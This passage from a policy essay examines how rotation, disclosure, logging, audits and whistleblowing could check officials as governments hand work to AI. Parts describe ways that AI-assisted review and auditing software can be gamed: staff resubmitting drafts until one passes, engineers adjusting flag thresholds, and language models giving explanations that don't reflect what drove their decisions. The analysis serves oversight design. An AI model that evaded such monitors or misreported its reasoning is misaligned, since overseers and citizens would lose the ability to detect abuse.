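Many Indian politicians have been unwilling to give up this power to move officials. When the central government consulted the states on a draft law, eleven agreed to a minimum stay of two years for district officers and ten refused. Large reshuffles have continued. In June 2025, Rajasthan moved 62 officers and Tamil Nadu moved 55, according to *Governance Shuffle*, a commentary from the Indian research and advocacy group CUTS. Officials described the Tamil Nadu moves as performance-driven, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

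### Who should control the schedule

Governments can also move officials by a published rule. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019), in *Making Moves Matter*, tested one with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. The tax department already moved about a third of its inspectors each year, through an opaque process open to political influence. Khan and colleagues randomly divided the inspectors' areas into groups of about ten, then randomly chose half the groups for a new system. At the end of the year, the inspectors in each of these groups would choose their next postings in order of how much their areas had improved on a measure of tax performance, with the most improved choosing first. The other groups kept the old process.

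Tax revenue in the groups with the new rule was about 5% higher in the first year and about 9% higher in the second. The growth rate of revenue rose by 41% in the first year and 30% in the second. The first year's gain came before anyone had moved, so it must have come from inspectors working for a better choice of posting. By the second year, the effect was close to that of a bonus scheme the same researchers had tested earlier, and the new rule did not increase the pay bill.

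Khan and colleagues tested postings as a reward, not as a way to separate people who have grown too close. An inspector who did well could choose to stay where he was, and 53% of inspectors ranked their existing area first before the experiment began. An inspector who took bribes from some taxpayers could therefore collect more tax from the others and keep his post. The rule also requires a common measure of performance, which ten tax inspectors have but a head of audits, a software engineer and a purchasing officer do not. Inspectors under the rule for two years running did no better than those under it once, perhaps because they risked losing a posting they had just earned.

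The experiment shows that a government department can give up its discretion over postings and collect more tax as a result. India gives up the same discretion when it assigns newly recruited administrators to states. A fixed procedure starts with the highest-ranked recruits and goes through the states in alphabetical order. At most a third of the recruits sent to a state can be natives of it. Iyer and Mani say that politicians and recruits have great difficulty influencing the result. Once the officers arrive, the state government has discretion over each of their postings.

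Rotation disperses power only if neither the ruler nor the officials who move control the schedule. Officials who controlled it could exchange posts with their friends. A law could set the date of each move in advance, and a public lottery among qualified people could decide who goes where. The lottery would sometimes give a post to someone other than the best candidate.

As with fixed terms, the law would need a minimum stay as well as a maximum, or a minister could still move officials after three months. Emergencies will require exceptions, but someone other than the minister should have to approve them and publish the reasons. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* may make it hard to protect that person from dismissal.

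### Rotation when AI does the work

Every study above concerns agencies staffed by people. AI could make rotation much less disruptive by preserving what officials know. Suppose a new head of audits wants to know why the office stopped examining a certain type of charity four years ago. At present she might have to find a predecessor who remembers. An AI system with access to the files could show her the original memo, the figures behind it and the objections that staff raised. If handovers took days instead of months, agencies could move people often enough to break up more exchanges of favours.

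But officials would have a reason to keep the most useful facts out of those files, because knowing things their colleagues don't makes them hard to replace. Some of the experience that Wu thinks nobody can write down may be unrecorded only for this reason. A lottery that can move an official at short notice gives her colleagues a reason to insist that she document her work, since one of them may soon have to do it.

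Easier handovers would also remove one of the few things that deter a ruler from using transfers to punish officials. A chief minister who moves 60 administrators in a month risks months of confusion, for which voters may blame him. If AI kept services running smoothly, he could move anyone who objected to an order, as often as he liked, without the public noticing.

Rotation could also mean that only the AI system and the people who operate it stay in an office permanently. Suppose a tax agency changes its head of audits every two years, while the same four engineers maintain the audit software for a decade. Each of the five heads learns the job from a system that the engineers configured. A company that wanted lenient treatment would do better to cultivate an engineer, because it can expect to deal with the engineer for years. In the game, *p* is low for the heads and high for the engineers.

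The agency would therefore have to rotate the engineers too, along with their access to the system. This would be difficult because few people may be qualified to maintain it, and in a small pool the same people soon end up working together again. If the engineers work for a supplier, the supplier decides when they move unless the contract sets a schedule.

Software can also continue a favour after the official who granted it has left. An official about to rotate might instruct the system to treat one company's tax returns as low-risk. The company would then benefit every year, whether or not it dealt with her again. To prevent this, each new head of audits could receive a list of every exception in the system, and any exception the new head did not approve could lapse. An independent auditor would have to check that the list was complete, since the engineers who produced it might have granted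 some of the exceptions themselves.

Periodically replacing the whole system would be a more thorough form of rotation. It would still fail if the agency trained the new system to reproduce the old one's decisions, because the new system could learn to favour the same companies.

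## What governments must disclose about their use of AI

If an official sets tax software to favour someone and then leaves her post, her successor can undo this only after discovering it. Citizens and legislators can't inspect the software, so they depend on what the agency must disclose.

Suppose a minister has the engineers change the audit software so that it picks more people who donate to an opposition party. The tax office receives 10 million returns a year and audits 1% of them. The party has 10,000 donors, so about 100 of them would normally face an audit. After the change, 1,000 do. The agency could disclose four different things:

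| What the agency discloses | What a donor could learn |
|---|---|
| That the system exists | Software helps to choose which returns to audit |
| What its instructions are | A donation to the party now makes an audit more likely |
| What it did in each case | The office audited 10% of the party's donors and 1% of everyone else |
| Who gave the orders | The minister asked for the change |

A system's instructions include its written directions, the goals its developers trained it to pursue and the thresholds it applies. Publishing them would not always expose a minister who used the system to target political donors. Engineers might have told the software to look more closely at customers of one small bank that most of those donors use. The instructions would then look harmless, and only the records of individual cases would reveal the targeting.

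Most of the duties now in force cover the existence of a system and little more.

### The American inventory

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. President Trump ordered this at the end of his first term, and Congress made it law in 2022. The think tank Brookings reports 710 uses for 2023 and 1,757 for 2024 in *For AI to make government work better, reduce risk and increase transparency*. Late filings raised the 2024 total to 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *AI Use by the US Government* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

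These totals are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the latest increase. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA had changed its reporting but hadn't changed its use of AI much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in development or on trial.

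The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's staff, decides what agencies must report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in, including the problem the AI should solve and its expected benefits, outputs, data and supplier. For a "high-impact" system already in use, the agency must also report whether it tested the system, assessed its effects and gave people a way to appeal. No field covers the system's instructions, its decisions in individual cases or the people who can change it, although agencies must link to any source code they have already made public.

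The disclosures are usually short. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text". Brookings found that more than half of all entries omit whether a contractor built the system. But even one sentence can be revealing. Schneier and Sanders noticed that an office in the health department had hired the data company Palantir to flag grant applications that conflict with the administration's ideology. Applicants can learn from this that the office screens their applications, but they also need to know what counts as a conflict.

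An agency can report each of twenty common uses of AI once for the whole organisation, without separate entries, unless the use is high-impact. These uses include ranking incoming email, searching the agency's records, summarising long reports and writing first drafts. OMB reasons that nobody could practicably list every use of everyday commercial software. But Niu expects software to gain control over what officials see through these functions. The public record would contain only four lines from a standard list even if a minister depended on such tools for nearly everything she knew about her department.

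### Which systems count as high-impact

Under President Biden, the stricter duties applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. They now apply only when its output is "the principal basis" for one. The share of uses in the stricter category fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number rose from 351 to 445. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost the stricter classification and eight had gained it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

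Offices also apply the test inconsistently. One tool predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. One Justice Department office lists it as high-impact, but another does not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because a person often makes the decision with the AI's output in front of them.

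The test is most lenient where human review is weakest. If an official approves 1,200 tax penalties in an eight-hour day, she has 24 seconds for each. In practice the software is deciding, but the agency can still truthfully write that an official decides. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) recommends monitoring how quickly officials approve AI recommendations and how often they override them. Publishing those figures would let outsiders check an agency's claim that the AI only advises, but OMB doesn't ask for them.

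### Missing and late entries

Agencies often fail to meet even these modest duties. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required risk information, though this figure includes safeguards that agencies described as still in progress.

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI systems or stop using them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact systems. The Energy Department had reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. They may have done so since, and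 Homeland Security was in a long partial shutdown at the time.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, more than three years after Congress made publication compulsory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, investigated the delay in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SBA officials said they couldn't determine why the earlier inventories weren't published, and blamed missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the SBA did have an internal list of 21 uses for 2024. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general was still asking for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

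This noncompliance looks more like neglect than concealment, but an automated agency would be more prone to such neglect. If only two people know how to compile the inventory and both leave, the agency can stop complying without anyone deciding to break the law.

Inventories are also hard to check from outside. GAO's audit of the IRS, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted 126 active uses in the agency's own inventory in June 2025. The following January, FedScoop counted only 61 IRS uses in the Treasury's public inventory. The difference may be legitimate, since agencies can report common tools collectively, drop uses that no longer meet the criteria and lawfully withhold others. But a reader of the public list can't tell which of these happened.

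Readers also can't easily follow one system over time, because OMB left the identifying numbers out of its combined lists for 2023 and 2024. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's for 2024. A missing entry doesn't by itself mean that an agency has stopped using the software.

### Laws that go further

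According to Schneier on Security, France's Digital Republic Act has since 2016 required agencies that automate an administrative decision to notify the people affected and let them appeal to a human reviewer. Citizens can also use public records requests to ask for the system's instructions, as well as confirmation that it exists.

That right is most useful when the algorithm is a set of rules that a person can read, as a tax formula may be. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and Caputo points out that nobody can yet interpret them well enough to recover the reasons for a decision. An agency could therefore release the entire model without helping a claimant understand why it rejected her claim.

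Canada launched a registry of government AI uses in 2025. It has long had a directive on automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. The directive requires agencies to score each system's risks, explain its risks and benefits in detail, and consult certain stakeholders from the time they conceive the system. Schneier and Sanders would also require agencies to hold a public comment period and respond to the comments.

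Britain and the Netherlands have public registers of government algorithms. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the section on policing and migration is not public.

### What the exemptions cover

American exemptions are wider. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory. Other agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system and withhold any entry that the law allows them to keep secret. OMB forbids them to withhold an entry merely to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. But each agency applies that rule to itself, and the only outside body sure to receive the withheld entries is OMB, which also works for the president.

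These exemptions matter more for entrenchment than their share of government work suggests. To make himself irremovable, a leader needs to watch his opponents, prosecute some of them and command enough armed force to deter the rest. Administrative software, such as a system for scheduling park maintenance, would help him much less. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* identifies the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement as the areas where government holds exclusive powers and existing checks are weak. In February 2026, newspapers reported that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's AI system Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a use that no inventory would have revealed.

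American law enforcement is only partly exempt from disclosing its AI uses. The Justice Department listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, and Homeland Security listed 86, including Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by matching their biometric data against a database. But some of the descriptions are vague, and both departments were among those that had posted no update after the April deadline.

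Brookings also notes that the inventory omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in 2025. DOGE worked inside civilian agencies that do have to publish inventories. If a president can avoid disclosure by sending his own team into an agency, the rules will not cover the uses he cares about most.

Governments can publish some information about secret AI systems without describing them. When an agency waives a safeguard for an AI use that it withholds from the public, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it has waived for each. The Defense Department must also publish summaries of its waivers, even though it is exempt from the inventory. OMB could require each agency to publish a count of all the uses it withholds. Legislators would then at least know to question a large increase,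 such as a rise from 40 to 400 in the year before an election.

### Logs of what government AI does

Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to designate them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies such as congressional committees or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI in national security. The proposal is brief and doesn't specify what a log should contain.

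Exposing the minister in the tax example would require each entry to include the return, the version of the software, the instructions in force, the result and the official who approved it. An auditor could then compare the results for the party's donors with those for everyone else. She could also delete the donation from a return and run the software again. If the risk score fell, the donation had raised it. Nobody can test a human inspector like this, because he would remember the case. The agency would have to keep old versions of the software so that auditors could rerun them.

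Tests like this matter because an AI system's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Forethought expects AI to be easier to audit than people, partly because AI systems "think out loud" and create records automatically. But Caputo warns that language models can give plausible explanations that don't reflect what drove the decision, and recommends checking the stated reasons against how the system behaves in similar cases.

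In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), Santoro thinks that audits and reporting requirements come too late to control the important choices, which officials make when they decide what an AI system should prioritise. He imagines a city whose AI platform gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. No single decision is clearly a mistake, because each follows the system's objectives. A complete record of cases would show where the money went, but citizens would also need to know who chose the objectives to find out who was responsible.

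Orders are the hardest of the four things to record. If a minister telephones an engineer, the log will show only that the engineer changed the instructions, and when. A rule could forbid any change without a written request from a named official. An engineer who acted on a phone call would then appear in the log as the person responsible, and so would have a good reason to insist on a written request. Automation could help, because a minister can give a subordinate an order without writing it down, but anyone who instructs an AI system has to enter the instruction somewhere.

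Forethought points out that government contracts often prohibit AI companies from retaining any data. The agency may therefore hold the only copy of the log, including any evidence of its own misconduct. Sending GAO a copy of each entry as the system creates it would make later alterations much easier to detect.

### A file on each system

Caputo proposes that agencies document each AI system rather than log each decision. An agency would have to compile a Model and System Dossier whenever it adopted an AI system that it would rely on to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would describe the system's role, data, test results and known weaknesses, and list changes to the system, the reasons for them and the officials who can authorise them. People who challenged a decision in court could use gaps in the dossier as evidence.

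An agency would also have to give notice when it made a "material" change to the software. Caputo would judge whether a change was material partly by whether approval rates moved by more than a threshold set in advance. That would catch an update that raised refusals of disability benefits from 40% to 55%, but it would miss the minister's change, because auditing 900 more donors would raise the tax office's overall audit rate only from 1% to 1.009%. Caputo would also consider whether a change affected some groups differently, but this would catch the minister's change only if somebody thought to test party donors as a group. The notice requirement might not apply at all, since the agency chooses whom to audit before it decides anybody's case.

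Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency provided good documentation, an approach Caputo calls deference to audit. This would reward agencies for testing their systems properly, and challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw. But an audit that checked only accuracy and racial bias could also protect a system that targeted political opponents.

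The choice of auditor is therefore crucial. Caputo suggests combining the agency's own audit unit, government auditors from outside the agency, such as GAO, and central review of the most important systems, perhaps by OMB. The audit unit and OMB are both in the executive branch, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has made it harder for Congress to protect officials there from dismissal. GAO works for Congress, so it is the better check on a president.

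### Secrecy, cost and privacy

Some secrecy has a legitimate purpose. If a tax office announced that it audits anyone who deducts more than 30% of their income, evaders would deduct 29%. Suppliers also argue that disclosure would give their trade secrets to competitors. Caputo answers that courts can let a challenger's experts examine a system under an order that restricts publication, and that an agency should explain what it can't disclose and why. He argues that a system nobody can evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights. Similarly, officials with security clearances could inspect military logs. Confidential inspection is weaker than publication, though, because voters can't see what the inspectors saw or whether they did anything about it.

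Caputo's own article also contains good evidence for the objection that disclosure is burdensome. The government recently spent three years changing one number in an air-quality standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Dossiers and logs could add another layer of paperwork. Caputo replies that agencies should document minor systems more lightly and can use one evaluation for many decisions. A $600,000 evaluation comes to 25 cents per claim over a year if the system decides 200,000 benefit claims a month. Forethought accepts that some rules could slow the adoption of AI, and worries about democracies falling behind foreign rivals. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce what government AI can do.

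Privacy is a harder problem, because officials could misuse the same logs that help expose abuse. A complete log from a benefits office would contain the medical and financial details of everyone who made a claim. Brookings cites a GAO report which found that OMB's guidance doesn't fully address the privacy risks of the AI that agencies already use. The log would also record which officials overrode the software or refused to approve its results, so a president who could search it freely could identify the people most likely to resist him. The agency could replace all the names with codes that only an outside auditor could match to people, but this would protect those officials only if the president couldn't replace the auditor.

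## Whether disclosure restrains officials

Suppose the tax office's secure log shows that the minister ordered more audits of opposition donors. The log will restrain her only if someone who can act on it reads it and she expected this before she gave the order.

A weakness at any of these points can cancel the strength of the others. Suppose the minister values harassing the donors at 12 and keeping her job at 100. She will hold back only if she puts the chance of dismissal above 12%. If there is an 80% chance that the log captures her order, a 50% chance that an auditor reads the entry and a 20% chance that anyone then removes her, the overall chance is 8%, and she goes ahead. Perfect logging would raise it only to 10%. An auditor who read every entry would raise it to 16%, which would deter the minister if she knew about the auditor.

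Researchers have tested parts of this sequence on village roads, in town halls and in a one-party parliament, all run by people.

### Road audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. After the work was finished, engineers took samples from each road, checked local prices and wages, and compared the real cost with the village's accounts.

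On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit cut this share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in villages that knew they would be audited. Most of the auditors' findings were procedural and could not have proved a crime. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the road jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some of them switched to favouritism that the audit was less likely to expose.

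Villages had to account for every rupiah, so the accounts looked complete even where money had disappeared. Olken could measure how much was missing only by digging up the roads. A tax office could likewise keep a flawless log of decisions that its software based on false data.

Olken also tried to get more villagers to examine the accounts. These village meetings usually drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the local elite, out of about 2,500 adults. In some villages, researchers handed out hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others, they added anonymous comment forms. Neither measure reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount overall. The invitations did reduce the money missing from wages, probably because workers had a reason to check their own pay. They had no effect on materials, which made up three-quarters of the cost and which nobody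 had a personal reason to count.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found that the invitations and forms did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit. The effect disappeared in villages with one, perhaps because villagers left the checking to the auditors. If so, a government that advertises powerful official audits of its AI could discourage citizens from keeping watch themselves.

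### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each town, and the government published their findings and sent them to prosecutors. In one town, a company charged R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and gave the mayor an apartment.

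Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to test whether voters act on such information. Among 373 first-term mayors, they compared those audited before the 2004 elections with those audited afterwards. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But publication before the vote cut that chance by seven percentage points for mayors with two reported corrupt practices, and by almost 14 for those with three.

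These effects did not show in the average because voters already expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected. Local radio made a large difference. In towns with one station, two reported violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 points, and a clean report raised it by 17. A report on a government website may therefore have little effect unless someone with an audience publicizes it.

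Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, asked whether the audits changed mayors' later behaviour. The lottery selected some towns more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare towns facing a second audit with towns facing their first. Corruption was 8% lower in towns with a previous audit, and legal action against officials was 20% more likely. In a December 2016 draft, they also reported that corruption fell by 7.5% when auditors visited a neighbouring town, if there were local media to carry the news.

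Mayors seem to have feared prosecutors more than voters. The December draft attributed 72% of the reduction to legal costs. That figure depends heavily on the model, since an earlier draft that Avis and colleagues circulated in July attributed 94% to all costs other than losing an election. Both drafts imply that publishing information does much less good where nobody prosecutes.

A mayor's chance of an audit in any one lottery averaged only 1.3%, so it mattered a great deal whether mayors expected one. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors told 120 towns that they would visit 30 of them a year later. This raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. They also cite research from Puerto Rico, where officials could anticipate the audits. Reports published just before an election reduced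 corruption there, but the effect faded in later rounds.

The results are less encouraging for appointed officials, who would hold most of the posts in an automated agency. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied bureaucrats in the same Brazilian programme. They found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt towns, even though the law allows severe penalties for corrupt bureaucrats.

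In both Brazil and Indonesia, the national government audited local officials who had no power over the auditors. A president who misuses the national government's AI has no superior to send auditors, and may be able to dismiss any who do come. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how a central government can control local officials than about how anyone can control the central government.

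### Publicity in Vietnam's National Assembly

In a one-party state, publicity can silence people who question the government. Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly may question ministers in person twice a year. Before the experiment, only about a third of delegates spoke in these sessions, and only about a third of those who spoke criticised top leaders.

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, worked with a leading online newspaper to create web pages for 144 Vietnamese delegates, chosen at random from more than 460. Each page carried transcripts of the delegate's remarks and a scorecard of their activity. On average, the publicity changed neither how many questions the delegates asked nor how critical they were. But it should have mattered more in provinces where more people could read the pages. In provinces with about as many internet subscriptions as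 Vietnam's two largest cities, delegates with pages asked fewer questions and reduced their criticism of ministers by more than 12% compared with other delegates.

Delegates with web pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had turned against them. Party officials had more often declined to renominate them or put them in districts that were harder to win.

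The finding about criticism is weaker than the finding of no average effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the web pages but not internet access, and delegates from Hanoi differ from delegates from mountain provinces in many other ways. In *Sunshine Works*, a World Bank comment on the experiment, Anderson (2013) objects to how the study interprets internet access and to pre-existing differences between the two groups of delegates. Anderson calculates that the same results predict a positive but statistically insignificant effect of publicity under the conditions in which more than 80% of delegates work.

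Publicity doesn't seem to have a similar effect on legislators in democracies. *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* examines American state legislatures, many of which have exempted themselves from open-government laws, arguing that openness prevents deals. The laws had negligible effects on how much legislators passed and how polarised they were.

Disclosure gives power to whoever can act on it, so it matters a great deal which officials it exposes and to whom. Brazil's auditors exposed people who were spending public money, and voters and prosecutors could punish them. In Vietnam, those exposed by the web pages were questioning the government, and the ruling party could punish them.

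### Review rules that a successor can learn

Even a review system that restrains today's officials may help a later government abuse its power. Peterson formally models how this could happen in three stages. First, a legislature sets up safeguards, such as limits on access and ways to challenge decisions. Then agencies adopt AI to save money or cut delays, and build standard checks around it. Finally, a new leader, who may be a democrat or an autocrat, inherits the whole system.

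The law clearly allows some actions and clearly forbids others, but many fall in between. For the system to work, every proposed action must either pass review or be flagged for delay, revision or rejection. Peterson calls the boundary between these two outcomes the "alignment surface", though in AI safety "alignment" usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its designers intended. An autocrat can submit an action, see whether it passes, adjust it and try again.

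Suppose the minister wants a rule that sends auditors to opposition donors. Her staff write draft after draft until one passes review, a rule about customers of a small bank that most of the donors use. If each draft has a 10% chance of passing and doing what she wants, and a rule that passes has a 50% chance of lasting long enough to matter, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 14% with three attempts and 87% with 40.

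The chance of success also rises with the number of places where an autocrat can try this and with how consistent the reviews are, because a trick that works in one office will then work in others. In the version of the model that Peterson uses for the main results, the chance that abuse succeeds by passing review is

1 − *e*^−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*).

Here *x* is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and *s* measures how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1. The baseline risk is *μ*₀, and *η* determines how much scale and standardisation add to it. Better safeguards reduce both *μ*₀ and *η*.

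Standardisation has a benefit too, since clear rules and records make openly illegal actions easier to detect and reverse. But most of that benefit comes early, while the risk from learnable rules keeps growing. The following figures are invented to show the pattern. They assume that an autocrat has taken over, half of all decisions go through the system, *μ*₀ is 0.1 and *η* is 2:

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
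|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 1 | 10% | 67% | 70% |

In this example, moderate standardisation makes the country safer, but full standardisation leaves it less safe than no standardisation. Peterson also derives the share of decisions going through the system at which abuse that passes review becomes more likely than not. With these numbers, that share is 59% at a standardisation of 0.5 and 30% at full standardisation.

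Peterson separates the two parts of such a reform and finds that making decisions easier for outsiders to inspect always reduces the risk, so the result is not an argument against auditing, though it can easily be misread as one. The danger comes from making approval more predictable for insiders. Governments tend to make both changes at once, because officials can learn how to get a decision approved from the same written criteria that auditors use to check it.

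Agencies may also have little choice but to standardise. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and an agency's reviewers can examine 500 by hand, they can judge 5% of cases individually. At 100,000 cases a day, that share falls to 0.5%, and fixed criteria have to settle the rest.

A temporary budget crisis can therefore push a government past the threshold, perhaps permanently. A later democratic government will want to keep the records and appeals while making the approval rules harder to exploit. But reworking a large system is expensive, and the government may decide that further repairs aren't worth the cost while the risk is still above the threshold.

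Peterson's results are theoretical. Some of the assumptions make the danger look smaller than it might be. For example, agencies in the model adopt AI in good faith, and openings in different systems are independent, whereas real agencies may share software that has the same weaknesses. The result about standardisation also depends on clearer rules still leaving many doubtful cases. If the rules settled those cases quickly enough, the extra risk could disappear. Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, actions that opponents contest but reviewers pass will be more common where AI review is broader and more standardised. Peterson does not test this prediction.

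The model also treats the safeguards as fixed once the autocrat takes power. A leader who could rewrite the review rules immediately would not need to learn them. The argument therefore fits best where courts or public opinion still force a leader to follow inherited procedures. The Indonesian officials who hired more relatives when they knew auditors were coming may have been behaving as the model describes, on a small scale.

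Peterson recommends limiting how many versions of an action a political office can submit and who sees the results. A separate body should run the review, so that officials can't turn its feedback straight into a working policy. Courts or other bodies should also be able to reverse harmful decisions quickly. In the minister's case, if the chance that a bad rule lasts fell from 50% to 10%, her overall chance of success would fall from 87% to 33%, even with 40 attempts. Also limiting her to three attempts would lower that to about 3%.

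The first of these remedies conflicts with some disclosure duties. If the agency publishes its exact approval criteria, the minister's staff can use them to get a rule approved. Publishing how the software treated different groups of taxpayers gives outsiders evidence of abuse while revealing less about how to pass the approval process. Random audits also help, because officials can't prepare for a check when they don't know what it will cover.

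### Employees who report wrongdoing

Many abuses come to light because an employee reports them. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars agencies from punishing most civilian employees who report lawbreaking. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, whose staff have narrower channels for complaints. The rules on disclosing AI use are also weakest in national security. Forethought wants whistleblower reform there, especially to let whistleblowers talk to Congress.

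Legal protection for whistleblowers matters less if few people are left to use it. A minister who wanted a tax office staffed by people to pursue opposition donors would need many auditors to cooperate. If 200 people knew about the scheme and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 98%. If software did the work and only five people knew, the chance would be under 10%.

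Even that figure is probably too high. A leaker is much easier to identify among five people than among 200, so each of the five has more to fear. The minister can also find five loyal people much more easily than 200. But the calculation for the larger office assumes that people decide independently, when in practice they often stay silent because their colleagues do. The real difference may therefore be smaller, but a leak would almost certainly still be more likely from the larger office.

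Peterson describes whistleblowers, leaks, uncooperative subordinates and rivalry between offices as irregular obstacles that make abuse depend on particular people. AI reduces that dependence, but it also removes people who might notice something they weren't told to look for. A clerk who lives in the district might recognise that half the people on an audit list are donors to one party, even if the selection rule never mentions the party.

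Automation could make the remaining whistleblowers more persuasive. An engineer with access to the system's log could show investigators the instruction, its date and the hundreds of audits that followed, whereas a clerk in a staffed office might have only her memory of what a supervisor said. Agencies often restrict access to such logs for good privacy reasons, so the law would have to let employees take this evidence to an outside body without committing an offence.

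The channel also has to be independent. In the Indonesian experiment, Olken found that anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed all of them. When the village government was involved, local elites could steer the forms to their supporters. A complaints system that an agency's leaders run, or whose software reports to them, would have the same weakness.

### Auditing AI with AI

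Software could replace the dwindling number of reviewers by searching the records that AI systems leave. Forethought expects those records to make AI easier to audit than people, but warns that ordinary human oversight will struggle to keep up with AI's speed. It says people are already trying to audit companies that use large amounts of AI labour, and it wants to test their methods and adapt them for secret government work.

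AI could make the biggest difference to whether anyone reads the records. Brazil's lottery audited towns at random partly because auditors couldn't visit all of them. Software could check every one of a tax office's 10 million decisions a year, although people would still have to investigate what it found. If it wrongly flagged one decision in a thousand, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year. Suppose the minister's order caused 900 extra audits of donors that year and the software flagged half of them. Investigators who examined 500 flags at random would find about 22 of the donor audits, probably enough to reveal a pattern if they compared them.

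But the software can check only what the records contain. Indonesian villages submitted accounts for all their spending, and only physical digging showed that the accounts were wrong. If someone enters false information about donors' incomes in a tax system, every later step may look correct. Auditors would still need to compare a sample of records with evidence from outside the agency, such as bank statements or interviews with taxpayers.

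Whoever controls the auditing software can decide what it misses. If the minister's engineers maintain it, they can raise the threshold for a flag or exclude certain cases, and the public will see a reassuring fall in alerts. If the minister can test her plans on it in private, her staff can learn how to avoid being flagged. A president who controls it can use it to find officials who resist orders as easily as those who break the law.

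An outside body such as the GAO could run the software on its own computers and receive the alerts before the agency did. It could also occasionally plant fake abuses in the records to check that the software still caught them. It should probably use a different supplier from the agency's. Peterson cites evidence that a tactic that defeats one AI model can sometimes defeat other companies' models, so a second supplier would reduce but not eliminate the risk of shared blind spots.

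Brazil took similar care with its human auditors, recruiting them by competitive examination, paying them well and sending them in teams. Ferrali and Kim add that the auditors' visits were short, which made it harder for local politicians to win them over. Auditing software would stay in place for years, so the engineers who maintain it would have much longer to become friendly with the people it monitors.

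## Routes into government for people outside it

Term limits and rotation create vacancies, but they don't determine who fills them. If an engineer who has maintained an agency's auditing software for ten years has to move on, the agency can replace her with an outsider or a colleague. Wu expects it to choose the colleague and proposes "formal re-entry pathways" as a remedy, but doesn't define them.

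A government could bring in people from outside by giving displaced officials a right to return, filling senior posts by open competition, or choosing ordinary citizens by lot, a method called sortition.

| Design | Who enters | What authority they get | Who controls entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring rights | Officials who lost their posts to automation | Whatever the vacant post carries | The agency, unless the law obliges it to take them |
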